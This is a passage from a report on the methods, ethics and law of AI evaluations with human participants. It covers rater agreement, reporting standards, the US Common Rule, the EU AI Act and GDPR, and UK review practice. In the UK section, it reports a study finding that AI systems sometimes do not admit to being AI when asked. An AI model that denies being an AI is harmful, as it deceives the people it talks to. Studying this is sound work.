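Evaluators also need to know how far the judges agree beyond what chance would produce. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

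κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two doctors each approve of 80 per cent of the answers, chance agreement is again 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 77 per cent, kappa is (0.77 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.28. Although the doctors agree on most answers, they have achieved little more than a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance.

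Low agreement can mean that the instructions were unclear, that the panel was unsuitable, or that medicine has no settled answer. High agreement doesn't prove quality either, since the twelve heart specialists might agree only because they follow the same hospital guidelines. McCaslin and colleagues note that settling disagreements by majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissent, while a single senior expert can have too much influence. It is safer to publish the individual marks alongside the final one. The judges also shouldn't know whether a person or a machine wrote the answer.

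Evaluators can compare an AI system's score with that of experts who attempt the same tasks. The word "expert" can mislead, though, because a biologist may know little about the branch of biology being tested. Experts who are short of time or poorly paid may also do worse than they could, which makes the system look more capable by comparison. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that would exaggerate the risk.

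### What researchers should report

The STREAM standard lists 28 items that a developer should report about a test of chemical or biological capabilities. If experts graded the answers, the report should give their number, qualifications and employers, how the evaluators recruited them, what instructions they received, and how closely they agreed. If experts took the test, the report should also say how much time they had, which aids they could use, and what incentives they had to try hard.

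This first version of the standard is for benchmarks, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies. Researchers should explain what they mean by a "novice", how they found participants, what experience and training in AI the participants had, and whether the models' safeguards were on. They should also state which effects the study was large enough to detect. Companies often leave out such basic facts. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that company reports frequently omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task. However, the standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy every item.

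*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also covers study design and analysis. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles: researchers should measure the skill they claim to measure, make sure that AI access caused the difference, say to whom the result applies, have strong enough statistical evidence, and let others check the work. The paper sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. In the laboratory trial, participants who attended nearly every session were more successful at one task with language models than without (p = 0.025). That result meets the usual threshold but not the stricter one, which seems a reasonable standard for one comparison among many.

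The guidelines also tie the strength of a claim to how far others can check it. Researchers should at least disclose what they did. It is better if they also share their data and code, and an independent party confirms that these are complete and work. The strongest evidence comes from repeating the analysis or the whole study. Publishing materials that could help an attacker would be reckless, so McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to omit sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. Describing participants' education or experience with chatbots will rarely help anyone build a weapon, so secrecy is a weak reason to leave out a description of the sample.

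Many people will read only a headline or a graph. To prevent misreadings of its first developer trial, METR (2025) kept adding context to the title and subtitle of the main graph, which its staff had first titled "AI Slows Down Developers". The paper's title also includes the period of the AI tools and the kind of developer. A headline for the laboratory trial could likewise read that novices, mostly undergraduates, were not measurably more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks with models from mid-2025 than with the internet alone. The trial doesn't support the shorter headline "AI doesn't help novices".

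## When does US law treat an AI evaluation as research on human subjects?

In the United States, an ethics board may review one AI evaluation while a nearly identical one goes ahead without review. The difference often depends on who funds the evaluation and what the team analyses, rather than on the risk to participants.

The main regulation is the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) version is part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Evaluators can determine whether it applies by asking four questions in order: whether there is a legal basis for applying the rule, whether the evaluation is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether an exemption applies.

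### Is there a legal hook?

Under section 46.101(a), the rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. Fifteen departments and agencies besides HHS adopted it in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Health Information & the Law's *Complete Overview of Regulations* lists NIST's parent, the Department of Commerce, among the adopters. A university that uses a NIST grant to test chatbots on volunteers therefore has to follow the rule, but a company that pays for the same test itself usually doesn't have to.

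Some evaluations without federal money still need a review. Many universities review all their research on people, whoever funds it. The rule also leaves stricter state laws in force (46.101(f)), and Maryland law applies the federal requirements to all research on human subjects in the state. Under 46.123(b), an agency deciding whether to support a project may consider whether the project's leaders have seriously failed to protect human subjects before, even in research that no federal rule covered. This gives companies that hope for federal research money a modest reason to protect participants in their private studies.

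### Is it research?

Section 46.102(l) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and includes testing and evaluation. The purpose of a study therefore matters more than its name. If the health service watches twenty patients use its chatbot to find out which button confuses them, it is improving a product, but it would be doing research if it designed the same sessions to learn how patients in general understand medical advice from chatbots.

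The most detailed federal advice on AI is SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). SACHRP was a committee of outside experts that advised HHS on protecting research participants until 2025. It accepted the argument that validating an algorithm, which means collecting data only to train it or check that it works, is not research if developers will use the algorithm only on the original dataset. For algorithms meant for a wider community or for data nobody has collected yet, SACHRP compared the work to developing a diagnostic test and recommended the same degree of oversight.

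That comparison is convincing for a program that a company will sell to hundreds of hospitals. But nearly every AI evaluation concerns future use. A hospital that checks a purchased program on its own X-rays also wants to know how the program will perform on next month's patients. If every such check counted as research, some hospitals might skip checking to avoid the paperwork. SACHRP's advice doesn't settle the matter, because it isn't official HHS policy.

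The definition of research excludes some activities, including journalism, public health surveillance and authorised operational activities in support of national security. Each agency decides which activities belong in the last category. An intelligence agency might apply the national security exclusion to an exercise in which its own staff attempt a cyberattack with a new model's help. A university that planned to publish the results of an uplift study would find it much harder to use that exclusion.

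### Is anyone a human subject?

A human subject is a living person "about whom" an investigator obtains information in one of two ways (46.102(e)). The investigator may interact with the person, or intervene in her surroundings, and then study the resulting information. An online questionnaire counts as interaction, even if it doesn't collect names. The investigator may also use or generate identifiable private information about the person without contacting her.

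Information is private if the person could reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, or if she provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could "readily" find out. A funded researcher who reads a named patient's conversations with the health chatbot is therefore studying a human subject, even if they have never met.

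### Does an exemption apply?

Two exemptions in 46.104(d) cover many evaluations with users. The exemption for surveys, interviews and educational tests applies if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily reveal who gave them.
2. Disclosure of the answers couldn't reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
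3. An ethics board checks the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality, which the rule calls a limited review.

The exemption for benign behavioural interventions lets researchers have adults do things such as play an online game or solve puzzles, if the adults agree in advance and one of the same three conditions holds. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. According to HHS guidance (2017), "brief" refers to the intervention, not to data collection.

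A half-hour session in which adults ask a chatbot about invented headaches probably qualifies for the exemption. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would hardly count as brief, and a session about the participant's own suicidal thoughts could do harm. The exemption allows deception only if participants agree to it beforehand, so researchers who want to pass off a chatbot as a human adviser must first tell participants that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purpose.

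The exemption in 46.104(d)(5) covers federal projects that study public benefit programmes, including how people apply for benefits. A federal agency could probably use this exemption to test a chatbot that helps people claim disability payments, if it first put the project on a public list. No ethics board would then have to review the test, even though a wrong answer from the chatbot could cause a claimant to lose her income.

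### Five cases

| Evaluation | Legal hook | Human subjects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university runs a federally funded trial of a health chatbot | Yes | The test users | Exempt if brief and harmless; otherwise a board reviews it |
| A federally funded university team pays crowdworkers to label a chatbot's answers | Yes | The workers, if the team studies them | Depends on the analysis |
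| A company hires contractors to red-team its model | Usually none | Usually nobody | Outside the rule |
| A company tests two chatbot versions on its users | Usually none | The users would be, if the rule applied | Outside the rule |
| Federally funded researchers reuse chat logs | Yes | The users, if the logs are private and identifiable | Often outside the rule or exempt |

Whether a board must review the university trial can depend on the participants' task. If 600 adults work through invented symptoms and the researchers don't record the participants' names, the trial is probably exempt. If participants instead ask about their own symptoms, bad advice could harm them, and a board must review the trial. It may also be a clinical trial, which the rule defines as a study that assigns people to an intervention to evaluate its effect on health-related outcomes (46.102(b)). In that case, the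 university or the funding agency must publish the consent form on a federal website within 60 days of the last participant's final visit.

Crowdworkers are the hardest case. Kaushik, Lipton and London argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) that a crowdworker's status depends on whom or what the data and the analysis are about. If a worker marks a chatbot's answer as unsafe and the team uses the mark only to score the chatbot, the information is about the chatbot. If the team asks whether older workers mark more answers as unsafe, the information is about the workers, and they become human subjects, even though their task may be the same.

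The three researchers also point out a loophole that arises when two teams split the work. Suppose one team collects labels to score a chatbot, removes the workers' names and publishes the data with their ages. A second team then uses the data to study how age affects judgement. Neither team has human subjects under the rule, because the first didn't study the workers and the second neither interacted with them nor has information that identifies them. A single team that did both would have had human subjects.

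SACHRP read "about whom" more broadly, at least for identifiable private information. It noted that when laboratories collect blood values from many people to establish a normal range, the phrase still applies to those people, although nobody wants to learn about them individually. This example applies only partly to raters, because a blood value is a fact about the person who gave the blood, whereas "answer 14 is unsafe" is mainly a judgement about answer 14.

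A team that might later want to compare its raters should consult a review board before it collects any data. Under section 46.119, if researchers start a project without human subjects and later decide to involve them, a board must review the research first. But if the raters have already done the work by then, the team can no longer ask for their consent beforehand.

Whether someone legally counts as a human subject may not reflect the risk they face. A red-team contractor who spends weeks trying to get descriptions of child abuse out of a model would usually not be a human subject, even with federal funding, because her work produces information about the model rather than about her. A student who spends ten minutes rating a chatbot's politeness might be one if the researchers study her opinions. Participants in an uplift study are human subjects if the rule applies, because the study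 measures what people can do.

A company that compares two chatbot versions on its users may be doing research on human subjects as the rule defines it, because it changes what people see, records how they react, and may want to draw general conclusions. But unless the work is federally funded or the rule applies for another reason, the company doesn't need the board review or informed consent that the rule would require.

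Facebook ran the best-known experiment of this kind. For a week in January 2012, it showed some of the 689,003 users in the experiment fewer emotional posts in their news feeds and measured whether their own posts became more positive or negative. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 and treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose review board decided that it didn't need to review his work because Facebook had conducted the experiment and he had seen only the results.

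The Common Rule would not have prohibited every such test, because a board can waive consent under 46.116(f). The research must involve no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of daily life or a routine examination. It must also be impracticable to do without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must inform participants afterwards. A test of two button colours would easily meet these conditions, but a test of whether a more flattering chatbot keeps lonely users talking longer might not, since it could make some of them more dependent on it.

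For chat logs, protection depends mostly on whether the researchers can tell who wrote them. If they receive logs without names and couldn't readily identify anyone, the research has no human subjects. If the logs do identify people, the research is still exempt when the logs are publicly available, or when the researchers record what they need without identities and promise not to contact or re-identify anyone (46.104(d)(4)). Research on hospital logs can also be exempt because a separate health privacy law covers them.

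Removing names often does little to hide a person's identity. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and one conversation reveals that its author was born in 1961, works as a midwife and has a rare illness. If these traits are unrelated and apply to one user in 70, one in 1,000 and one in 500, then about 1,000,000 / (70 × 1,000 × 500), or 0.03, users would be expected to match all three, so the author is almost certainly the only one. Whether the researchers could "readily" identify her depends on what other data they have.

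SACHRP concluded in 2022 that much AI research complies with the rule but may not adequately protect people. Section 46.102(e)(7) requires agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year of the revised rule and at least every four years after that. SACHRP said this review was overdue. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed identifiability as an open issue, along with whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers reuse their private information to develop AI.

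### What a board may consider

If no exemption applies, an ethics board with at least five members reviews the research. At least one must be a non-scientist and at least one must have no connection to the institution (46.107). The institution's managers can stop a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected (46.112).

Before approving a study, the board must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that they will obtain consent where the rule requires it, and that the selection of subjects is equitable (46.111). Equitable selection puts the Belmont Report's principle of justice into practice, but it does not require a representative sample. In judging selection, the board must consider the purpose and setting of the research and the particular problems of studying people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children, prisoners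 and people in poverty.

The board also has to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained. Under 46.111(a)(2), it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. Suppose the health service wants to know whether its chatbot could replace the telephone advice line. The board can count the value of finding out in the study's favour, but it should not count against the study the harm that closing the line could later do to callers, most of whom aren't subjects.

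SACHRP criticised this imbalance, which also affects consent forms. The forms must describe expected benefits "to the subject or to others", but only the risks to the subject. According to SACHRP, the most important harms of AI research fall on groups, for example when a system reinforces an existing bias. It said most boards would read the rule as preventing them from considering such harms.

There are good reasons for the restriction. If a board could reject a study for its possible political consequences, its members might block research they dislike, and five people who know about clinical trials may be bad at predicting how an AI system will affect a labour market. The study may also show that the feared harm is unlikely. But someone has to consider the long-range effects that the board can't, and the Common Rule doesn't assign this task to anyone.

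American Indian tribes have more power than other communities because they can pass their own laws on research, which the Common Rule leaves in force. SACHRP mentions genetic research at Arizona State University, where members of the Havasupai Tribe objected after learning that researchers had used their blood for studies they hadn't knowingly agreed to. SACHRP noted that many other groups have equally strong shared values but no comparable legal protection. It recommended that HHS create forums where such groups could discuss how to protect their interests, and that HHS consider benefits and harms to groups when funding AI research.

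### Children

Research on children that HHS conducts or supports must meet additional requirements (46.401 to 46.409). The exemption for benign interventions covers only adults, and the survey exemption doesn't cover surveys or interviews with children. So an HHS-funded team that wants to ask fifteen-year-olds about their chatbots normally needs a board's approval, even if the questions are harmless.

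The board can approve a minimal-risk study if there are adequate arrangements to get the child's agreement, which the rule calls assent, and a parent's permission. One parent is usually enough. A riskier study must either offer the child a prospect of direct benefit, or present only a minor increase over minimal risk and be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition. Both parents normally have to agree to a study of the second kind. Any other study needs the HHS secretary's approval, after expert advice and public comment.

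A board can waive parents' permission if requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the children being studied, and if the researchers substitute another suitable protection (46.408(c)). The rule gives neglected and abused children as examples. A study of teenagers who turn to a chatbot because of violence at home might qualify, but wanting to include teenagers who use chatbots secretly probably wouldn't be enough.

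### AI medical devices

Companies that test medical products are subject to oversight even when they fund the tests themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on consent and ethics boards, in parts 50 and 56 of title 21, for clinical studies of the products it regulates. It also has its own definitions of research and subject, which Marshall University's *What is human subject research?* traces to several parts of the FDA regulations. An evaluation can therefore fall under only the FDA rules or only the Common Rule.

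If the health service's chatbot tells patients whether to call an ambulance, it may well be a medical device. A company testing its safety and effectiveness on real patients would then probably need a review board's approval and the patients' consent. The FDA rules probably don't apply to tests of a general chatbot that the company doesn't offer for medical use, even though people will ask it about chest pain.

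A federally funded trial of an AI device can fall under both sets of rules. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress told HHS to harmonise them as far as possible. The FDA proposed changes in September 2022 but had not finalised them by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, so researchers still have to check both sets.

### Proposals for company research

Policymakers have long proposed extending protection to private research. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a presidential commission created in 1995, recommended a federal law guaranteeing independent review and informed consent in both publicly and privately sponsored research, according to Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*. In 2019, Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act, which Congress did not pass. It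 would have required very large online services to obtain informed consent for behavioural experiments on users and to set up independent review boards.

Companies can also set up boards voluntarily, as Facebook did after the criticism of its experiment. A company board knows the product and can act before a test starts, but its members may hesitate to stop a project that their employer wants. It would be more credible with an outside member, published decisions, and a guarantee that managers can't overrule a rejection. A company can instead pay a commercial board, which is outside the company but depends on its clients' fees. Public Citizen, a campaign group, notes that commercial boards have taken on a larger role in research oversight in recent years.

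The usual objection is that review would be slow and expensive. If a company runs 1,000 tests a year and a five-person board spends two hours per member on each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, about the annual work of six full-time employees. But most tests don't need the full board. If one reviewer cleared 950 harmless tests in 15 minutes each and the board considered only the other 50, the total would be about 740 hours. The Common Rule already has a similar procedure for minor cases: one experienced reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject it (46.110). The delay might still matter to a team that releases changes every day.

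Defenders of company experiments, such as the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, raise another objection. They argue that a company may give all its users a new version without asking anyone, so it makes little sense to require special permission when it gives the version to half of them and checks whether it does harm. This is a strong argument against burdensome rules for tests of two versions that the company could reasonably release anyway. It doesn't justify testing a version that the company expects to hurt people, or one it designed only to see how they would react.

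Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers harms to society that ordinary review boards leave out. Bernstein and colleagues described it in a 2021 paper that SACHRP included in its reading list. Applicants to a participating grant programme must describe in writing the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes. Researchers receive the money only after completing the process.

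In a survey after the first year, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project (95 per cent interval: 37 to 77 per cent). All respondents were willing to use it again. This suggests that researchers find the process tolerable and that it makes some of them think, but not that it prevented any harm. The panel consisted of academics, who may know little about the people a system will affect. A company that finances its own research doesn't need the grant, so a similar review there would need another means of enforcement, such as a rule that no test starts without it.

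### After SACHRP

SACHRP can no longer develop its advice on AI because HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025 (HHS, *SACHRP Committee*). Since 2003, its expert volunteers had advised the agencies that regulate research on people (Bourque and Hesse, 2025, *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*). It was one of 77 advisory boards that HHS disbanded in 2025, more than a quarter of the department's total, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

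Former SACHRP members have formed an independent successor, NACHRP, which can continue to publish advice but doesn't have SACHRP's formal role of advising the HHS secretary. The Common Rule, including its definitions and exemptions, is still in force. The HHS office that oversees ethics boards also still exists, though Public Citizen describes its enforcement as rare. A university board deciding whether crowdworkers are human subjects will therefore have to rely largely on its own reading of the rule.

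## Which rules apply in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

A US company that pays for its own evaluation usually has few obligations to participants under research law. Who pays matters much less in the European Union, where data protection law covers nearly every study that records information about identifiable people. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for some tests of high-risk systems. The United Kingdom has data protection rules much like the EU's but isn't bound by the AI Act.

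### What the AI Act exempts

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the 2024 AI Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to an online guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exemptions for research, which the Digital Omnibus left in place. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, such as a chatbot a university builds for its own experiments. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

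A test is therefore exempt if a company invites forty people to its laboratory to ask a prototype about invented symptoms, but not if the company puts the same prototype on the health service's website, where patients may act on the advice. An online trial in which participants work at home from invented symptoms is harder to classify, but it is probably closer to a laboratory study because nobody's treatment depends on the answers.

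The EU AI Act also covers foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU, so they can't avoid its rules by keeping their servers in their own countries.

### Testing high-risk systems on people

Articles 60 and 61 of the Act regulate real-world tests of high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. A company can therefore use Article 60 to test a health chatbot that counts as a high-risk medical device, but it must also follow any testing rules in medical device law.

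The company needs a real-world testing plan that describes the test's aims, methods, location, population, duration, monitoring and organisation. If the plan for the health chatbot mentions only adults under 60, a regulator can ask why before the test begins.

Article 60 also covers approval of the plan, time limits, withdrawal, reversible outcomes and the protection of vulnerable people, and the Omnibus didn't change those paragraphs. The reversibility condition is hard for a health chatbot to meet. If the chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, a nurse who reads the conversation within minutes can ring him and correct the advice, but if he is having a stroke and nobody reads it until the next day, the harm may be permanent. The company would therefore need to have staff follow the conversations live or limit the test to complaints that can safely wait.

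Under Article 61, people must freely give informed consent before a company tests the system on them. The opening of the article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires the information they receive to be concise, clear, relevant and understandable. Participants must be told the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause them. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* shows that they must also be told the conditions of the test, including its expected duration. A sentence in the website's terms of use would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

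The company must also register the test. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, the entry includes the company's contact details and an identification number unique across the EU, and the company must keep the entry up to date.

These two articles cover only pre-release tests of high-risk systems, so they leave out many evaluations. A company that compares two versions of an ordinary chatbot on its existing users doesn't need their consent under Article 61. The article probably wouldn't have covered Facebook's 2012 experiment with emotional posts either, although data protection law would have applied.

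The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes factory robots, to Section B of Annex I, and the new Article 60a applies to that section. Each country decides whether to allow real-world tests of these products. A country that allows them must first notify the European Commission of its rules, and the company and the national authority must agree on a testing plan.

Companies can also test within a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development of a new system for a limited time. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027. If a sandbox project involves personal data, the data protection authority helps supervise it, so the company can settle data protection questions at the same time.

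### What applies now

The Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems. These duties, set out in the first three sections of Chapter III, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. But Articles 60 and 61 are in Chapter VI, as Mishcon de Reya's *Chapter 6 Measures in Support of Innovation* shows, so they appear to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

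It is safer to follow both articles now, even though the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, but Article 60 refers directly to the annexes, so relying on that argument to skip consent would be a considerable risk.

From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits using AI to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union explain that the prohibition on child sexual abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate red teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law recognises a defence. Testers who might produce such material, as some of Meta's contractors feared they would, therefore need advice on their own country's criminal law. To test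 for intimate images of adults, they can use pictures of people who have explicitly agreed to the test.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. Unlike the Common Rule, it protects a crowdworker even if the study is only about the chatbot she rates. The team has duties towards her if it holds her account number, age and the labels she chose.

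First, the team needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest that the participant's own interests don't outweigh. Agreeing to take part in a test is separate from consenting to the use of that data. For example, a public university might ask volunteers to consent to the trial but rely on its public task to process their answers. It still has to tell them what it will do with the data.

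Second, the GDPR restricts the use of special categories of data, including ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation may use such data only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that allows its use for research with suitable safeguards. A chat about chest pain contains health data even if the researchers never asked for any.

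Third, the organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, the organisation describes the planned processing, judges whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and how to reduce them. A trial that stores thousands of patients' conversations would almost certainly need one. A hospital can reuse parts of this assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment that the AI Act requires of some organisations.

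The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for scientific research, such as those on reusing data and how long data can be kept. In return, researchers must have safeguards, such as collecting only the data they need and replacing names with codes. Calling a study research can therefore reduce a company's obligations in the EU, whereas in the United States it can bring the study under the Common Rule.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the national data protection authorities, is working out what qualifies as scientific research under the GDPR. The board released a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) for public consultation in April. The guidelines apply to academic, public and commercial research but do not address other EU or national laws on research, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines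 on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). Once final, they will be the board's authoritative interpretation of the GDPR on this subject, according to Baker Botts' *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026).

*Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026), a research compliance newsletter article, summarises the draft's six signs of scientific research: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiability, independence, a contribution to society and the potential to advance knowledge. Review by an ethics committee counts as evidence of ethical standards, but the GDPR doesn't always require it. A company that secretly tests which replies keep users talking longest, and never publishes the results, would have trouble showing most of these signs.

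The draft also covers broad consent, in which people agree to future studies that nobody has planned yet. According to techinhsr, the draft calls for further safeguards, such as an independent body to give an opinion on each new project. If the health service keeps trial conversations for later research, such a body could stop it from using them in ways the patients would not have expected.

### How to check a sample for ethnicity or disability

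To find out whether a chatbot fails disabled users or an ethnic minority, evaluators need to know which participants belong to these groups. The GDPR restricts this kind of information most. A team that never asks for it protects its participants' privacy but can't tell whether the chatbot discriminates against them.

The simplest lawful route is usually to ask for explicit consent and let people decline. But refusals can make a representative sample look unrepresentative. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 participants belong to a minority, the same share as in the population, but 40 per cent of that minority decline to state their ethnicity, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Of the 870 who answer, 60 belong to the minority, or 6.9 per cent. Weighting the sample to correct this apparent gap would give the minority's answers too much influence. Evaluators should therefore report how many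 people declined, and explain why they are asking, since some people will answer once they know the reason.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid asking sensitive questions. For a chatbot, they may only need to match the sample on reading ability, first language or experience with AI. None of these is special category data in itself, although a rare language can reveal a person's ethnicity. Asking whether someone uses a screen reader may be more useful than asking for a diagnosis, but it still reveals something about their health. These substitutes also can't show whether a chatbot treats two equally fluent speakers differently because of their names.

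An anonymous questionnaire falls outside the GDPR, but removing names may not make it anonymous. If the team can't link anonymous demographic answers to the conversations, it can describe its sample but can't compare results between groups.

The AI Act provides another route. Article 10(5) used to let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. These newly included organisations may rely on it only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

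1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough.
2. Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
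6. Its records explain why it needed these data and no others.

The health service should be able to meet the first condition, because studies in which tests with simulated users missed a chatbot's failures with particular groups are good evidence that synthetic data can't replace real participants. The fourth and fifth conditions are harder to reconcile with good science, because outsiders can't check a result if they may not see the data, and nobody can repeat the analysis after the data have been deleted. If the health service wants an outside team to verify its findings, it should ask participants for explicit consent to that from the start.

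Article 4a is also about bias in AI systems. It clearly supports comparing rates of harmful advice between ethnic groups, but it is less certain that it covers merely counting how many members of each group signed up. It does not require newly included organisations to look for bias, so a company among them can avoid finding out whether its system is biased.

### Government research in the United Kingdom

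UK evaluators must follow the UK's version of the GDPR, which also restricts the use of special-category data and requires impact assessments for high-risk processing. Whether an ethics committee reviews a study depends largely on where the study takes place. Research that recruits patients through the National Health Service normally needs approval from one of its research ethics committees, while a private company testing a shopping chatbot may not need ethics approval at all.

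The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced models for the government. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study released by AISI, shows how the department reviews such work. The study examined whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. Researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries short scenarios, such as a chat with a bank, and had them type or say what they would ask to find out whether they were dealing with a machine. People asked directly in only 31 per cent of the 3,152 responses. Their questions varied much more than machine-generated ones, and in the tests that followed, the wording of a question affected the systems' honesty more than the choice of model did.

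An internal DSIT committee, set up to review research with human participants, approved the study. It considered ethics and data protection together, including whether the study needed an impact assessment. Reviewing them together makes sense because the researchers treat the voice recordings as biometric data, and both the ethical and legal risks depend on who can listen to them. However, the committee belongs to the department whose research it reviews, and the paper doesn't mention any outside members, whereas a US review board must have at least one.

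Participants received at least £12 an hour. They could leave by closing the browser, and those who did were entitled to partial payment for the questions they had answered. The researchers collected no names or contact details and kept demographic answers separate from the responses. They published the written responses openly, but outside researchers must submit a proposal to get the voice recordings.

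The consent form fits this arrangement poorly. Under the form, only a small number of researchers would see the raw data, and any public data would be "aggregated" so that nobody could identify participants. But the public dataset contains individual written responses, each with a code for the participant's session. The published form also doesn't mention voice recordings, although participants may have received that information separately. A typed question to an imaginary bank carries little risk, but a consent form should still describe what will be published, and a committee that reviews ethics and data protection together is well placed to notice when a form fails to do so.

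The form also names the principal researcher as the contact for concerns and formal complaints. Someone who wants to complain about her would have to write to her, so a contact on the committee would have been better.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, sets ethical principles for medical research with human participants, including research on identifiable data. It isn't law, but ethics committees and medical journals often expect researchers to follow it. It calls for an ethics committee to review the study plan before the research begins, and for researchers to engage with participants and their communities before, during and after the study. It covers a trial of whether a chatbot helps patients decide on treatment, but not a test of whether customers can tell a chatbot from a bank clerk.

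### One study under three sets of rules

Suppose a university recruits 600 adults online to test a prototype chatbot. The participants ask it about invented symptoms and then choose what they would do. The researchers record each person's age, ethnicity and platform account number, but not their name.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main rules** | Common Rule, if there is federal funding or another legal hook | GDPR; Articles 60 and 61 probably don't apply, because the symptoms are invented | UK data protection law |
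| **Ethics review** | Probably exempt, though the university may require a check | Depends on national law and the university | Depends on the university |
| **Ethnicity** | No special category, but the team must protect identifiable answers | Explicit consent or another exception | Explicit consent or another exception |
| **If a company runs the trial** | Usually outside the Common Rule | GDPR still applies | Data protection law still applies |
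| **If patients ask about their own symptoms** | A board reviews the trial if the Common Rule applies; FDA rules may apply to a medical device | Health data, so probably an impact assessment; Articles 60 and 61 if the chatbot is high-risk | Health data, so probably an impact assessment; health service review if it recruits the patients |

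## What protection do participants need in practice?

Research law does not cover many of the people who take part in AI evaluations, and an ethics board may never learn whether researchers followed its advice. Protection therefore depends largely on the evaluators. They need to work out what could go wrong for each participant, because a measure that helps a red-team tester may be useless to someone filling in a questionnaire.

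### An experiment on people who didn't know about it

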